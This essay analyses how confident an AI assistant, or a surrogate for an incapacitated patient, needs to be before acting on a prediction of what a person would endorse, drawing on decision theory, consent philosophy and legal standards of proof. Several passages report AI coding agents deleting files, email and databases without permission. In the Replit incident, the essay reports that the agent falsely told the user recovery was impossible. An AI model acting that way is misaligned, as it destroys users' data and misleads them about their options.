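# Acceptable error rates for acting on an AI's prediction of a person's endorsement

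## What it means to act on a predicted endorsement

Software assistants built on large language models (programs that learn from text to produce text) now edit and delete files, send email, and book travel on people's behalf. Instructions never cover every step of such a task, so the assistant often has to guess whether the person would approve of a step they didn't mention. Developers want assistants to do this. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, for example, describes agents as expected to fill in details on their own while controlling the side effects. Doctors and relatives face the same problem when they decide for patients who cannot speak. In both settings, some predictions of a person's approval will be wrong. An acceptable error rate is how often they can be wrong, and in which direction, before acting on them stops being justified.

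A user tells an assistant to "clean up" their files, which include duplicates, temporary files and a folder that nobody has opened for three years. The user may want that folder deleted, but it may also hold the only copy of something. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives a more blatant example of a misunderstood task, in which the user asks for a tidier desktop and the assistant deletes every file on it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding agents (assistants that run commands on a programmer's machine) a casual request to tidy a directory of five files. Two were project files, two were plainly trash, and the fifth, named .env.old, was the only copy of the credentials for a live service. Three of the four agents deleted it. The word "old" in a filename is decent evidence that nobody wants the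 file, but this file was still needed.

The hospital case comes from *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024). S, a married woman of 26, collapses at home in cardiac arrest. Doctors resuscitate her, but six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no advance directive (a record of the treatment she would want), and her husband and parents disagree strongly about what she would have wanted. Where people prize individual choice, the usual standard for a surrogate (someone who decides for a patient who cannot) is substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have decided.

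A patient preference predictor is an algorithm that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. The original proposal relied on surveys of people who share the patient's age, gender and similar characteristics. Earp and colleagues would instead train a language model on the patient's own emails, posts, health records and past treatment decisions. The result would be a kind of digital twin, a language model given data about one person and asked to answer as that person would. A survey-based predictor might predict that most young women like S would refuse the feeding, while a model trained on S's own writing gives a high chance that she would want it. In January 2024 the personalised version was still hypothetical, and Earp and colleagues knew of nobody who had built or tested one.

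Unlike the user with the folder, S can't answer a question beforehand or complain afterwards, so nobody will ever learn whether the prediction about her was right. The error rate of any predictor that doctors consult about her therefore has to be measured on other people, who answered hypothetical questions while they were well.

### Endorsement, choice, desire and consent

Here, endorsing an act means approving of it on reflection, given a plain account of what it involves. An attributed endorsement is a system's judgement that a particular person would approve of an act, when the person has not said so.

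Philosophers of autonomy write more often about endorsing one's own motives than about endorsing what others do, but their distinctions apply to both. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, starts from Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who desires the drug, does not want that desire to move her, and takes the drug anyway. She does not endorse her choice. Philosophers disagree about what attitude she lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* list a higher-order desire (Frankfurt's early view), a judgement that the action makes sense in terms of one's values (Gary Watson's), and conformity to one's policies (Michael Bratman's). On any of these views, a record of what someone did is only evidence of what they endorse. Earp and colleagues mention purchasing histories as possible training data, but a model trained on the addict's purchases might predict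 her next one correctly and still be wrong about what she endorses. A passing desire is even weaker evidence, as when a user mutters that the whole hard drive can go to hell without approving of wiping it.

A person can also endorse a motive in one sense but not in another. Killmister describes Sally, who drives to her holiday because she fears flying, although she believes the fear is irrational. Killmister argues that taking the fear as a reason to act and thinking it reasonable are two separate forms of endorsement, and Sally may give only the first. Somebody must therefore decide which form counts before an assistant that books her travel can predict her endorsement. The workable course is probably to use the considered answer she would give if asked about the act itself ("shall I book the flight?") and ignore her opinion of her fears.

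Her answer may depend on when she is asked. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) ties reflective endorsement to the preferences a person holds at the end of a chosen period. It proposes a measure that rises when the person would by then prefer some readily available revision of what happened, and requires that measure to stay below a fixed tolerance. Deleting the old folder may look fine after a week but count as an error after a year, if a tax inspector has by then asked for the receipts in it. The choice of period therefore changes the measured error rate even though the system stays the same. A long period also has a drawback, since people get used to what has happened to them, and an assistant that persuaded its users to accept its actions would score well. S has no later standpoint to consult. For patients like S, Earp and colleagues ask what the patient would endorse if she were autonomous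 now.

Consent differs from all of these because it changes what other people are permitted to do. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, gives the example of a host who lets someone he dislikes come to his party, and so consents to something he does not want. A person can also be willing without having consented, as when she would be happy for a flatmate to borrow her mug but has never said so. Some philosophers, including Tom Dougherty, hold that consent requires an act of communication, which a prediction cannot replace. Error rates still matter on this view, both for how much blame someone deserves for acting on a bad guess and for the many acts that need no fresh consent. OpenAI's rules for its models allow some acts of the second kind. The assistant may fill in details within a scope the user has agreed to, but it must seek approval before going further, even if doing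 so seems to be in the user's best interest.

Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, reply to Dougherty that consent is just an attitude and can exist unspoken. That view makes prediction more relevant, since there is an unspoken attitude to predict. But as Bolinger explains, those who hold it still blame a person who borrows a mug without good reason to think the owner agrees, even if the owner does agree. A person can also be blameless without having permission. In one of Bolinger's cases, a nurse hands a doctor a signed consent form and says he saw the patient sign it, though the patient never did. The doctor who operates is blameless, yet she wrongs the patient and owes compensation. Similarly, a low error rate can excuse someone who relied on a prediction, but it does not settle what they owe the person about whom the prediction was wrong.

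In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch separates two concerns that are both called autonomy. Nonalienation is roughly that what happens to a person fits her own values, and sovereignty is roughly that she gets to decide. Acting on an accurate prediction can serve nonalienation, but it is much harder to see how it could serve sovereignty.

### Four outcomes, two of them errors

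A system that has to settle the matter without asking can act or refrain, and the person either endorses the act or does not.

| | The person endorses the act | The person does not endorse the act |
|---|---|---|
| **The system acts** | Endorsed act: the folder goes, and the user is glad | False attribution: the folder goes, and the user wanted it |
| **The system refrains** | Missed endorsement: the folder stays, and the user wanted it gone | Correct restraint: the folder stays, and the user is glad |

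A false attribution is acting on an attributed endorsement when the person does not endorse the act. A missed endorsement is not doing something the person would have endorsed. If withdrawing the feeding is the act in S's case, a false attribution ends the life of someone who wanted to keep living, and a missed endorsement prolongs the life of someone who would have wanted it to end. If continued feeding is the act instead, the two names swap. This is easy to miss in the file case, because leaving a folder where it is looks plainly like doing nothing.

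The stakes are how much the person loses from each of the two errors, wrongly acting and wrongly holding back. Wrongly deleting a folder may destroy its owner's thesis, while wrongly keeping it only adds some clutter. Comparing these losses gives the act threshold, the probability of endorsement above which acting is justified. The system can often ask first, but a question takes the person's time and attention and delays the task. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to delete six months of old promotional email, and the recommended reply proposes archiving the messages instead so that the user can recover any that turn out to matter.

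*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, 207 of which describe confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Deletions made up 39% of those 207. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover the data, 23% described total loss and another 17% partial loss. Because people post about disasters and the researchers searched for misuse, these figures show how severe the bad cases are, but not how common they are. Such a collection also excludes missed endorsements.

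An agent can also make an unwanted deletion without making a false attribution. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reviews several reported incidents of destruction without consent. In one, an agent purged the email of a safety director at Meta, who believed it had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised their conversation. In another, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got the path to the user's home directory wrong and deleted the directory. If the reports are right, the first deletion resulted from a lost instruction and the second from an error in execution, so better predictions of what the person would approve of would not have prevented either.

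### Two meanings of "error rate"

"Error rate" can mean the share of unendorsed acts that the system does anyway (the false positive rate) or the share of the system's acts that are unendorsed (the false discovery rate). These two rates can be very different.

Suppose a system considers 1,000 possible acts and does those it predicts a person would endorse. The person would endorse 800 of them, and the system correctly judges 90% of the endorsed acts and 90% of the unendorsed ones. It does 720 of the 800 endorsed acts and 20 of the 200 unendorsed ones, so 2.7% of its 740 acts are unendorsed. If the person would endorse only 200 of the 1,000, the same system, with the same accuracy, does 180 of the 200 endorsed acts and 80 of the 800 unendorsed ones, so 31% of its 260 acts are unendorsed.

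The false positive rate is 10% both times. The difference lies in the base rate, the share of all candidate acts that the person would endorse. With *b* for the base rate and *a* for the share of each kind that the system judges correctly, the share of its acts that are unendorsed is

(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*) / [(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*) + *ba*].

To bring the error rate among its acts back down to 2.7% at the low base rate while still doing 180 endorsed acts, the system could do only 5 of the 800 unendorsed ones. It would have to judge more than 99% of the unendorsed acts correctly, whereas 90% was enough at the high base rate. The error rates are reversed for the acts the system held back from. The person would have welcomed 80 of those 260 acts (31%) at the high base rate, but only 20 of 740 (2.7%) at the low one.

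A user who reads a log of the assistant's actions will notice the false discovery rate. An engineer comparing two systems may prefer the false positive rate, because it stays the same when only the share of acts the user would endorse changes. A reader can't tell from a claim that an assistant is "90% accurate" how many of its deletions the user will regret or how much harm each one will do.

Base rates also depend on which actions the system considers. An assistant that looks only at temporary files has a base rate close to 100%, and it can safely follow OpenAI's advice to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants. If it also considers every folder untouched for a year, the base rate drops, and its record gets worse even though it is no less skilled. A survey-based predictor for S is little more than a refined base rate, the share of people like her who would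 want the feeding to stop.

Published figures often use other denominators. Qu and colleagues report an "overeager rate", the share of runs in which an agent takes at least one out-of-scope action. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rate was 0.0% when the prompt spelled out what the agent had permission to touch and 17.1% when the researchers removed that passage. Because one run can contain many acts, 17.1% is neither of the two error rates. It also depends on the limits the researchers set for each task, which may not match what a particular user would endorse.

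Accuracy of 90% is also different from confidence of 90%. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its predictions come true, so that nine in ten of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. If the system in the example were calibrated, its average confidence in the acts it did would be about 97% at the high base rate and 69% at the low one. If it moved from the first setting to the second without adjusting its confidence, it would be overconfident about the acts it did, even though it could still distinguish wanted from unwanted acts as well as before. Coverage, the share of cases in which a system is confident enough to act without asking, would also change. If the system asked about everything it did not do, its coverage would be 74% in the first setting and 26% in the second, where the person would still not want nearly a third of the acts it did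 without asking.

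## How much confidence acting requires

An assistant may be 60% or 95% confident that the user wants an old folder deleted, but it must either delete the folder or leave it. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes a threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and the yes-or-no decision to act. The threshold is easiest to work out for a system that cannot ask the user, and so can only act or refrain.

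### Deriving the threshold

Write *p* for the probability that the person endorses the act, L_F for the loss from a false attribution and L_M for the loss from a missed endorsement. If the system acts, it errs only when the person does not endorse the act, so its expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is (1 − *p*)L_F. If it refrains, it errs only when the person does endorse the act, so its expected loss is *p*L_M. Acting is better when

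(1 − *p*)L_F < *p*L_M.

Adding *p*L_F to both sides gives L_F < *p*(L_F + L_M), and dividing by the sum of the losses gives

*p* > L_F / (L_F + L_M).

The right-hand side is the act threshold. It depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other.

| Loss from a false attribution : loss from a missed endorsement | Act threshold | Highest acceptable chance that an act is unendorsed |
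|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 : 1 | 0.75 | 1 in 4 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| 99 : 1 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |

Suppose the user would need eight hours to rebuild a wrongly deleted folder, and five minutes to find and delete an unwanted one herself. Wrongly deleting the folder would take her 96 times as long to fix as wrongly keeping it, so the assistant should delete it only if it is about 99% confident that she wants it gone.

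The last column gives the highest acceptable chance that any single act is unendorsed. A calibrated system with a threshold of 0.9 will do many things it is 97% or 99% sure about, so fewer than one in ten of its acts will be unendorsed. Accuracy alone cannot justify an act, because the chance that the act is unendorsed also depends on the base rate. The system described earlier, which judged 90% of cases correctly, did 720 endorsed acts for every 20 unendorsed ones when the base rate was high. It could justifiably act in that case as long as a false attribution was less than 36 times as bad as a missed endorsement. At the low base rate it did 180 endorsed acts for every 80 unendorsed ones, and the limit fell to 2.25 times.

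All of this assumes that the system's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves*, which applies the same threshold to disease predictions, makes the same assumption. If an assistant reports 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time, it will pass a threshold of 0.9 even though its accuracy is below that.

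The two losses are differences between outcomes, and this is easy to get wrong. L_F is how much worse off the person is if the system does something she does not endorse than if it had left the matter alone. L_M is how much worse off she is if the system leaves undone something she does endorse than if it had done it. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, gives the general version for a trial, with a value for each of the four outcomes. In the terms used here, it is

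(correct restraint − false attribution) / [(correct restraint − false attribution) + (endorsed act − missed endorsement)].

Suppose an assistant can buy a user a concert ticket. A ticket she wants leaves her £20 better off, counting her enjoyment, and one she does not want leaves her £60 worse off. Buying nothing leaves her where she is. L_F is therefore 60, L_M is 20, and the threshold is 0.75. A developer who counted only harm relative to the present would set L_M to zero, because nothing visible happens when the assistant does not buy. The threshold would then be 1, and the assistant would never buy a ticket.

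### The rule in courts and clinics

The law professor John Kaplan proposed this rule for juries in a 1968 article in the *Stanford Law Review*. Ligertwood, in *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976), sets out his derivation. Let D_i be the disutility (the badness, expressed as a number) of convicting an innocent person, D_g the disutility of acquitting a guilty one, and P the probability of guilt. The jury should convict when P × D_g is greater than (1 − P) × D_i, which gives

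P > 1 / (1 + D_g / D_i).

Multiplying the top and bottom by D_i turns this into D_i / (D_i + D_g), the same formula as before, with wrongful conviction in place of false attribution. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the jury needs a probability of guilt above 10/11, or about 91%. If the two errors are equally bad, as Ligertwood takes a British law reform committee to have implied, anything over 50% is enough.

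Kaplan's critics objected that he assigned values only to the two errors and ignored the two correct verdicts. Günther defends this simplification for criminal trials, arguing that convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent are equally just. The objection is stronger for an AI assistant, because buying a ticket the user wants and correctly buying nothing are not equally good for the user. Measuring the loss from each error as the difference in value between it and the correct choice answers the objection.

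Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought the rule into medicine in 1975, for a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) presents their rule as treating when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), which is again H / (H + B). B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating a patient who doesn't. Pauker and Kassirer's better-known article, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derives two thresholds for a doctor who can also order a test. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between. Ordering a test is roughly like an assistant asking the user a question.

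Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a particular patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. Suppose that 20% of people with a disease suffer a serious clot if untreated, and that a drug halves this risk but causes serious bleeding in 2% of those who take it. For every 100 people with the disease who take it, the drug prevents ten clots and causes two bleeds. A patient who thinks a clot and a bleed equally bad should take it if the probability of disease is above 2/10, or 20%. For a patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a clot, the same evidence gives a threshold of 40%.

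Thresholds for predicted endorsement vary between people in the same way. This complicates the case of S, the young woman in a persistent vegetative state. Her doctors would need to predict both what she would choose and how much worse she would consider one mistake than the other. If a patient preference predictor estimates only her choice, someone else has to estimate how she would compare the mistakes.

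Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same fact in both the probability and the losses. A developer would make this mistake by rating unwanted deletions as especially bad because users seldom want deletions. That fact already lowers *p*, so counting it again in L_F makes the assistant too cautious.

### What higher stakes change

Doubling both losses leaves the threshold unchanged, because the 2 cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. If wrongly paying a bill is three times as bad for the user as wrongly leaving it unpaid, an assistant needs 75% confidence to pay it, whether the bill is £50 or £5,000. Higher stakes raise the threshold only when they multiply the loss from wrongly acting by more than the loss from wrongly not acting. If the old folder turns out to contain a thesis, wrongly deleting it becomes far worse, while the clutter from keeping it stays the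 same. Raising the ratio of the two losses from 9:1 to 99:1 raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99.

The result is uncomfortable in S's case. If ending her life against her will and prolonging it against her will would be equally bad for her, her doctors need only a probability above 50% to withdraw the feeding. One response is to deny that the errors are equally bad. But part of the discomfort probably comes from the expected loss, which does grow with the stakes. At the threshold, it is L_F × L_M / (L_F + L_M), which doubles when both losses double. The more S has to lose, the more effort is worth spending to find out what she wanted before anyone decides. Once there is nothing more to find out, the size of the stakes gives no further reason to favour either option.

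In criminal law, the confidence needed to convict depends on which errors get worse as the punishment increases. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, a set of course notes, raises the question of whether a wrongful acquittal gets worse along with a wrongful conviction. On Günther's account, a wrongful acquittal is equally bad whatever the sentence, while a wrongful conviction gets worse with the punishment. If a wrongful conviction is *s* times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold probability of guilt for conviction is *s* / (*s* + 1). To illustrate, he supposes that every three years in prison add one unit of severity, so a 30-year murder sentence gives an *s* of 10 and a threshold of 10/11.

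*How to Be Reasonable* (2016), a blog post, uses a simple model to argue the opposite, that harsher sentences need less proof. Its standard balances an average person's risk of being wrongly convicted against their risk of becoming a victim of crime. A one-year sentence deters too few crimes to justify convicting an innocent person, so jurors should demand strong evidence. A 50-year sentence deters many more, so they should convict even on fairly weak evidence. Both arguments weigh one error against the other, but they reach opposite conclusions because only this one includes deterrence.

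Requiring an assistant to be 99% confident before any high-stakes act makes sense only if wrongly acting would do much more harm than wrongly failing to act. That is often true of deleting a file or sending an email, but not of submitting a visa application that is due at midnight while the user is on a plane. The confidence required also depends on whether anyone can undo the error, since that changes the size of the loss.

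### The same evidence for two different acts

Alexander Guerrero argues in "The Epistemology of Consent", a chapter in a 2021 collection, that moral stakes affect how much evidence of consent a person needs. A blog post, *Summary of 'The Epistemology of Consent' by Alexander Guerrero*, paraphrases his main example. Jack and Jill each want to know whether anyone lives in a house that is in fact abandoned. Jack is counting the town's residents. Jill's job is to demolish the house if it is vacant. Jack asks the neighbours, knocks on the door and peers inside, then repeats these checks a week later. It seems plausible that he knows the house is empty. Jill makes the same checks with the same results, but it is much less clear that she has checked enough to go ahead with the demolition.

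Guerrero thinks we should accept at least one of two claims about such cases. One, which philosophers call moral encroachment, is that the stakes affect whether Jill is justified in believing the house is empty. The other is that Jill is permitted to believe what Jack believes, but it would be wrong for her to act on that belief without more evidence.

Guerrero describes the state of mind behind consent as an "attitude of affirmative endorsement", and holds that a justified but mistaken belief that someone has this attitude excuses the person who acts on it from blame. This excuse requires stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. He regards sex as a high-stakes case, and suggests that "affirmative consent" is a good standard for the evidence required.

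The threshold formula captures much of the claim about action. Suppose that after the checks, Jack and Jill are each 99% confident that the house is empty. Jack needs only 50% confidence to record it as empty, because wrongly recording it as empty is about as bad as wrongly recording it as occupied. If killing an occupant is 10,000 times as bad as leaving a vacant house standing, Jill needs 99.99% confidence to demolish it, so her 99% is not enough.

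Moral encroachment is harder to fit into the formula, which uses a probability rather than plain belief. If the danger lowered Jill's probability as well as raising her threshold, she would count the danger twice. A system that lowered its predictions for dangerous acts would also lose its calibration, since people would endorse more than 90% of the dangerous acts it rated at 90%.

Australian lawyers have had a version of this dispute. In the 1938 divorce case *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, Justice Dixon held that the gravity of a finding's consequences affects whether a court can be reasonably satisfied that the finding is true. Some commentators argued that the required standard of proof stays fixed, and that gravity only affects where the balance of probabilities lies. Ligertwood replies that the consequences of finding adultery do not affect how likely the adultery was and can only affect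 how much proof a court should want.

A defender of moral encroachment can accept this and say that the danger leaves Jill's confidence at 99% but means she is no longer entitled to believe outright that the house is empty. That version has a practical use, because people and software often store conclusions without probabilities. Jack may write "vacant" in the town register, but Jill shouldn't demolish the house just because she read his entry. An assistant might save a note that the user no longer needs her 2019 receipts. That note could be good enough to justify leaving them out of search results but much too weak to justify deleting them.

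The formula also looks better than it might because Jill's stakes are lopsided. Suppose instead that a landslide has trapped a neighbour, and rescuers can reach him in time only if she demolishes the house at once. Demolishing it with someone inside would kill one person and save another, so on a count of lives L_F is about zero. Under the formula, she may demolish the house even if she thinks it is probably occupied. Many people would want her to be much surer that it was empty. They may think killing is worse than failing to save, in which case L_F should include that difference. Or they may think she needs a better kind of evidence, a requirement that no ratio of losses can express.

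Some philosophers take the second view of sexual consent. Lackey, in *Sexual Consent and Epistemic Agency*, argues that a person can know that someone has consented to sex and still not be permitted to act on that knowledge. *Proper address and epistemic conditions for acting on sexual consent* discusses a case in which someone knows of the consent only from another person's testimony. It agrees that acting would be wrong, but attributes this to a deficiency in the consent itself rather than to the agent's lack of firsthand evidence. On either explanation, raising *p* from 95% to 99.9% does not make acting permissible. Deleting a duplicate file is a very different case, but for intimate acts the threshold is at best one condition among several.

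Even where probability matters, the person estimating it may do so poorly. A short note on Guerrero's chapter, also titled *The Epistemology of Consent* (2018), quotes him as saying that people "consistently and substantially overrate" their ability to judge others' mental states. Guerrero also suggests that endorsement may come in degrees, whereas the formula treats it as a yes or a no. One user may be certain to feel lukewarm about a deletion, while another has a 50% chance of being delighted and a 50% chance of being furious. A single probability can hide this difference unless somebody has decided how much enthusiasm counts as endorsement.

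### Putting both losses on one scale

The formula assumes that somebody can say how many times worse one error is than the other. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, Kaplan's approach does not assume utilitarianism, but it does need numerical values and comparisons between different people's gains and losses. A critic can object that nobody can say how many hours of clutter are as bad as losing a dead parent's letters, let alone compare an unwanted death with an unwanted year of life.

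Comparisons between people matter less here than in a trial, because the user bears the consequences of both kinds of error herself. The outcomes still need numerical values, and Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, explains the standard way of getting them. The decision-maker gives the best outcome a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, then considers whether they would rather have a middling outcome for certain or a gamble between the best and the worst. The odds at which the two seem equally attractive determine the middling outcome's value.

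For the folder, the best outcome is deleting one the user doesn't want, and the worst is deleting one she does. Suppose she doesn't much mind an extra folder, and is indifferent between leaving any folder alone and a deletion with a 90% chance of being one she wanted. Leaving the folder alone then has a value of 0.9 whether or not she wants it, so L_F is 0.9, L_M is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9. The threshold equals the probability she gave for the gamble, so nobody had to assign a value to her letters.

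She may find 90% too exact, but a range is often enough. If she knows only that a wrong deletion is between 20 and 100 times as bad as a wrongly kept folder, the threshold is between about 95% and 99%. An assistant that is 70% confident should leave the folder, and one that is 99.5% confident may delete it. Her range leaves the decision unclear only when the assistant's confidence falls between the two thresholds.

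This reply is much weaker for S. Nobody can offer her gambles, and if her relatives can't rule out that either error is several times worse than the other, the range of possible thresholds covers most of the scale. A range from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, gives no guidance when the predictor's answer is 65%. Tribe also worries that when people quantify only some of the relevant factors, the ones that are easy to quantify crowd out the rest, so partial quantification may produce more mistakes than none. A hospital with a precise probability from a predictor and only a vague sense of the losses would run this risk.

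### Wronging someone for a large enough benefit

The other main objection is that the formula permits almost any wrong if the benefit is big enough. Ligertwood describes a man charged with one burglary during a spate of them. If he committed them all, acquitting him would be disastrous. If he is innocent, a jury might think that convicting him does little harm, since he is unemployed, has a bad record and has no family to support, and his conviction would deter the real burglar. D_g would then be much larger than D_i, so the formula would let the jury convict him on slight evidence. Ligertwood notes that criminal law has never allowed this, and keeps the standard of proof fixed whatever the consequences.

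Günther replies by limiting which losses count. On his account, a judge may consider only whether the verdict gives the defendant what he deserves and whether it punishes him undeservedly, not whether it deters crime. A wrongful conviction always involves some undeserved punishment and a wrongful acquittal involves none, so a wrongful conviction is always worse and the threshold must always be above 50%.

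A similar limit suits assistants. If only the user's losses count, a company cannot lower the threshold for deleting her files by pointing to what it saves on storage. Her losses also have to be measured by her own values. Suppose cancelling her poker subscription would save her a lot of money, but she would object to it. If a developer scored outcomes by the user's bank balance, cancelling would count as a gain even when she didn't endorse it. L_F would then be negative, and the assistant would cancel however sure it was that she would refuse, so its prediction of her endorsement would have no effect on the decision.

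Even with both limits, a large enough L_M can push the threshold far below 50%. If a missed endorsement is 99 times as bad as a false attribution, the formula lets the assistant act on a 1% chance that the user would approve. Any justification for acting in such a case must come from something other than a judgement that she would endorse the act. A floor of 50% would limit the assistant to acts she is at least as likely as not to endorse, but for assistants this is an added rule. Günther derives his floor from the premise that wrongful convictions are always the worse error, and whether false attributions are always worse than missed endorsements is disputed.

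Counting only wrongs, instead of losses, leads to the opposite extreme. Bolinger imagines a world without consent, in which surgery is permissible only if the patient stably and autonomously wants it. Arnold asks Beth for an operation that would probably improve his life but is not strictly necessary. If she operates and he turns out not to have wanted it all things considered, she has seriously wronged him and owes him compensation, however sincere his request. She wrongs no one by declining, so L_M is zero, the threshold is 1, and Arnold can't find a surgeon. In the real world, his consent solves the problem by moving the risk of a mistake from Beth to him, but even a very good prediction that he would consent leaves the risk with her.

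Tribe also suggests that it may be intrinsically immoral to condemn a man while accepting, for the sake of public safety, a one-in-twenty chance that he is innocent. He argues more firmly that a court that openly convicts someone despite a measured doubt about their guilt fails to show that person the respect they are owed. He sees a large difference between tolerating a system in which juries do their best and still convict one innocent person in a hundred, and telling juries to aim for that rate.

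The worry about sacrifice is much weaker when the person who bears the risk is also the one who benefits. A defendant convicted at 95% confidence bears the risk of error for everyone else's safety, whereas a user whose assistant deletes files at 95% confidence bears it for her own convenience, and she may have chosen the threshold. The worry about respect is harder to dismiss in a hospital. Parents who learned that doctors had stopped feeding their daughter because a predictor gave a 91% probability that she would endorse it, and the threshold was 90%, might reasonably feel that nobody had considered her. Hiding the figure would spare them that feeling, but it would not make the doctors less likely to be wrong.

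## How reversibility changes the threshold

If an assistant wrongly deletes a user's only copy of a folder, she might need eight hours to rebuild it. But if the folder is still in her computer's trash, she can restore it in a minute, as long as she notices the deletion before the trash empties. The assistant has to estimate how likely each outcome is before it can tell how confident it needs to be that she would endorse the deletion.

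Three quantities go into the estimate. Let *d* be the chance that someone notices the error in time to undo it, *u* the cost of undoing it (including any harm done in the meantime), and *H* the lasting harm if nobody undoes it. The loss from a false attribution is then

L_F = *d* × *u* + (1 − *d*) × *H*,

and the act threshold is still L_F / (L_F + L_M). The table shows what happens when the lasting harm is 100, undoing the error costs 2, and a missed endorsement costs 10.

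| Chance that someone notices in time (*d*) | Loss from a false attribution | Act threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 11.8 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.84 |
| 0 (nothing can be undone) | 100 | 0.91 |

Noticing more errors lowers the threshold much more here than making them easier to fix. At *d* = 0.9, reducing the burden of undoing an error from 2 to 0 lowers the threshold from 0.54 to 0.50, while raising *d* to 0.95 lowers it to 0.41.

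Under the top row, an assistant could do things the user probably doesn't want, because she can always reverse them. In practice, *d* would soon fall below 1, because an assistant that acted at 17% confidence would send her so many notices of actions to reverse that she would probably stop reading them.

### An undo option that nobody uses

Suppose the folder holds tax receipts that the user opens once a year, and the trash keeps files for 30 days. If the assistant deletes the folder on an arbitrary day without telling her, she has about an 8% chance of looking for it before the trash empties. The threshold is then 0.90, almost the same as for permanent deletion. If the assistant tells her what it deleted, and she reads nine in ten of these messages in time, the threshold is 0.54. An undo option gives little protection unless something prompts the person to use it. The chance of noticing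 an error, *d*, also depends on which files the assistant deletes. People quickly miss files they use every day, but an assistant that tidies old folders deletes the ones they are least likely to miss.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had told it to change nothing without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

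When Lemkin asked about getting the data back, the agent wrongly replied that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July, in which he wrote that the rollback had worked. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation already described rollbacks as covering database changes. It also quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who called the deletion unacceptable and said that users could restore a project from backup with one click. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, and he did not publish his full instructions to the agent, but the reports agree that he recovered the data.

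Lemkin knew about the deletion and a remedy existed, but the agent's answer could easily have stopped him from trying it. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the answer. The chance *d* therefore depends on whether the person notices the error, whether a working backup exists, and whether the person tries it. If a user notices 95% of deletions, the backup works 95% of the time and she always tries it, *d* is about 0.90 and the threshold in the example is 0.54. If a false message that recovery is impossible stops her from trying the backup half the time, *d* falls to 0.45 and the threshold rises to 0.85.

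People can also be wrong about whether a backup exists. In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the database of a startup called PocketOS. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the founder's complaint that his cloud provider, Railway, let a single command erase a storage volume without confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, it then restored the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. The recovery does not show that the deletion was low-risk, because an agent has to use the value of *d* that it has reason to believe when it acts.

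### The value of waiting

Even when an assistant is confident enough to act, it may do better to wait if it will soon know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument about developing wild land. A planner who leaves the land wild can still build on it later, but can't restore the wilderness after building. If the planner expects to learn how much people value the land, leaving it wild is worth something extra. Economists call this extra the quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when the decision-maker is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

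Suppose an assistant is 95% confident that a user wants a folder deleted, and nobody can restore the folder once it is gone. Wrongly deleting it has a loss of 100 and wrongly keeping it has a loss of 10, so the threshold for deletion is 0.91. Deleting it today has an expected loss of 5, compared with 9.5 for keeping it for good. Waiting until Friday is better than either if the delay causes a loss of 1, because the user will do her tax return that day and the assistant will then see whether she needs the folder. The expected loss of waiting is therefore only 1. If she could easily restore the folder, so that wrongly deleting it had a loss of 2, deleting it today would have an expected loss of 0.1 and would be better than waiting.

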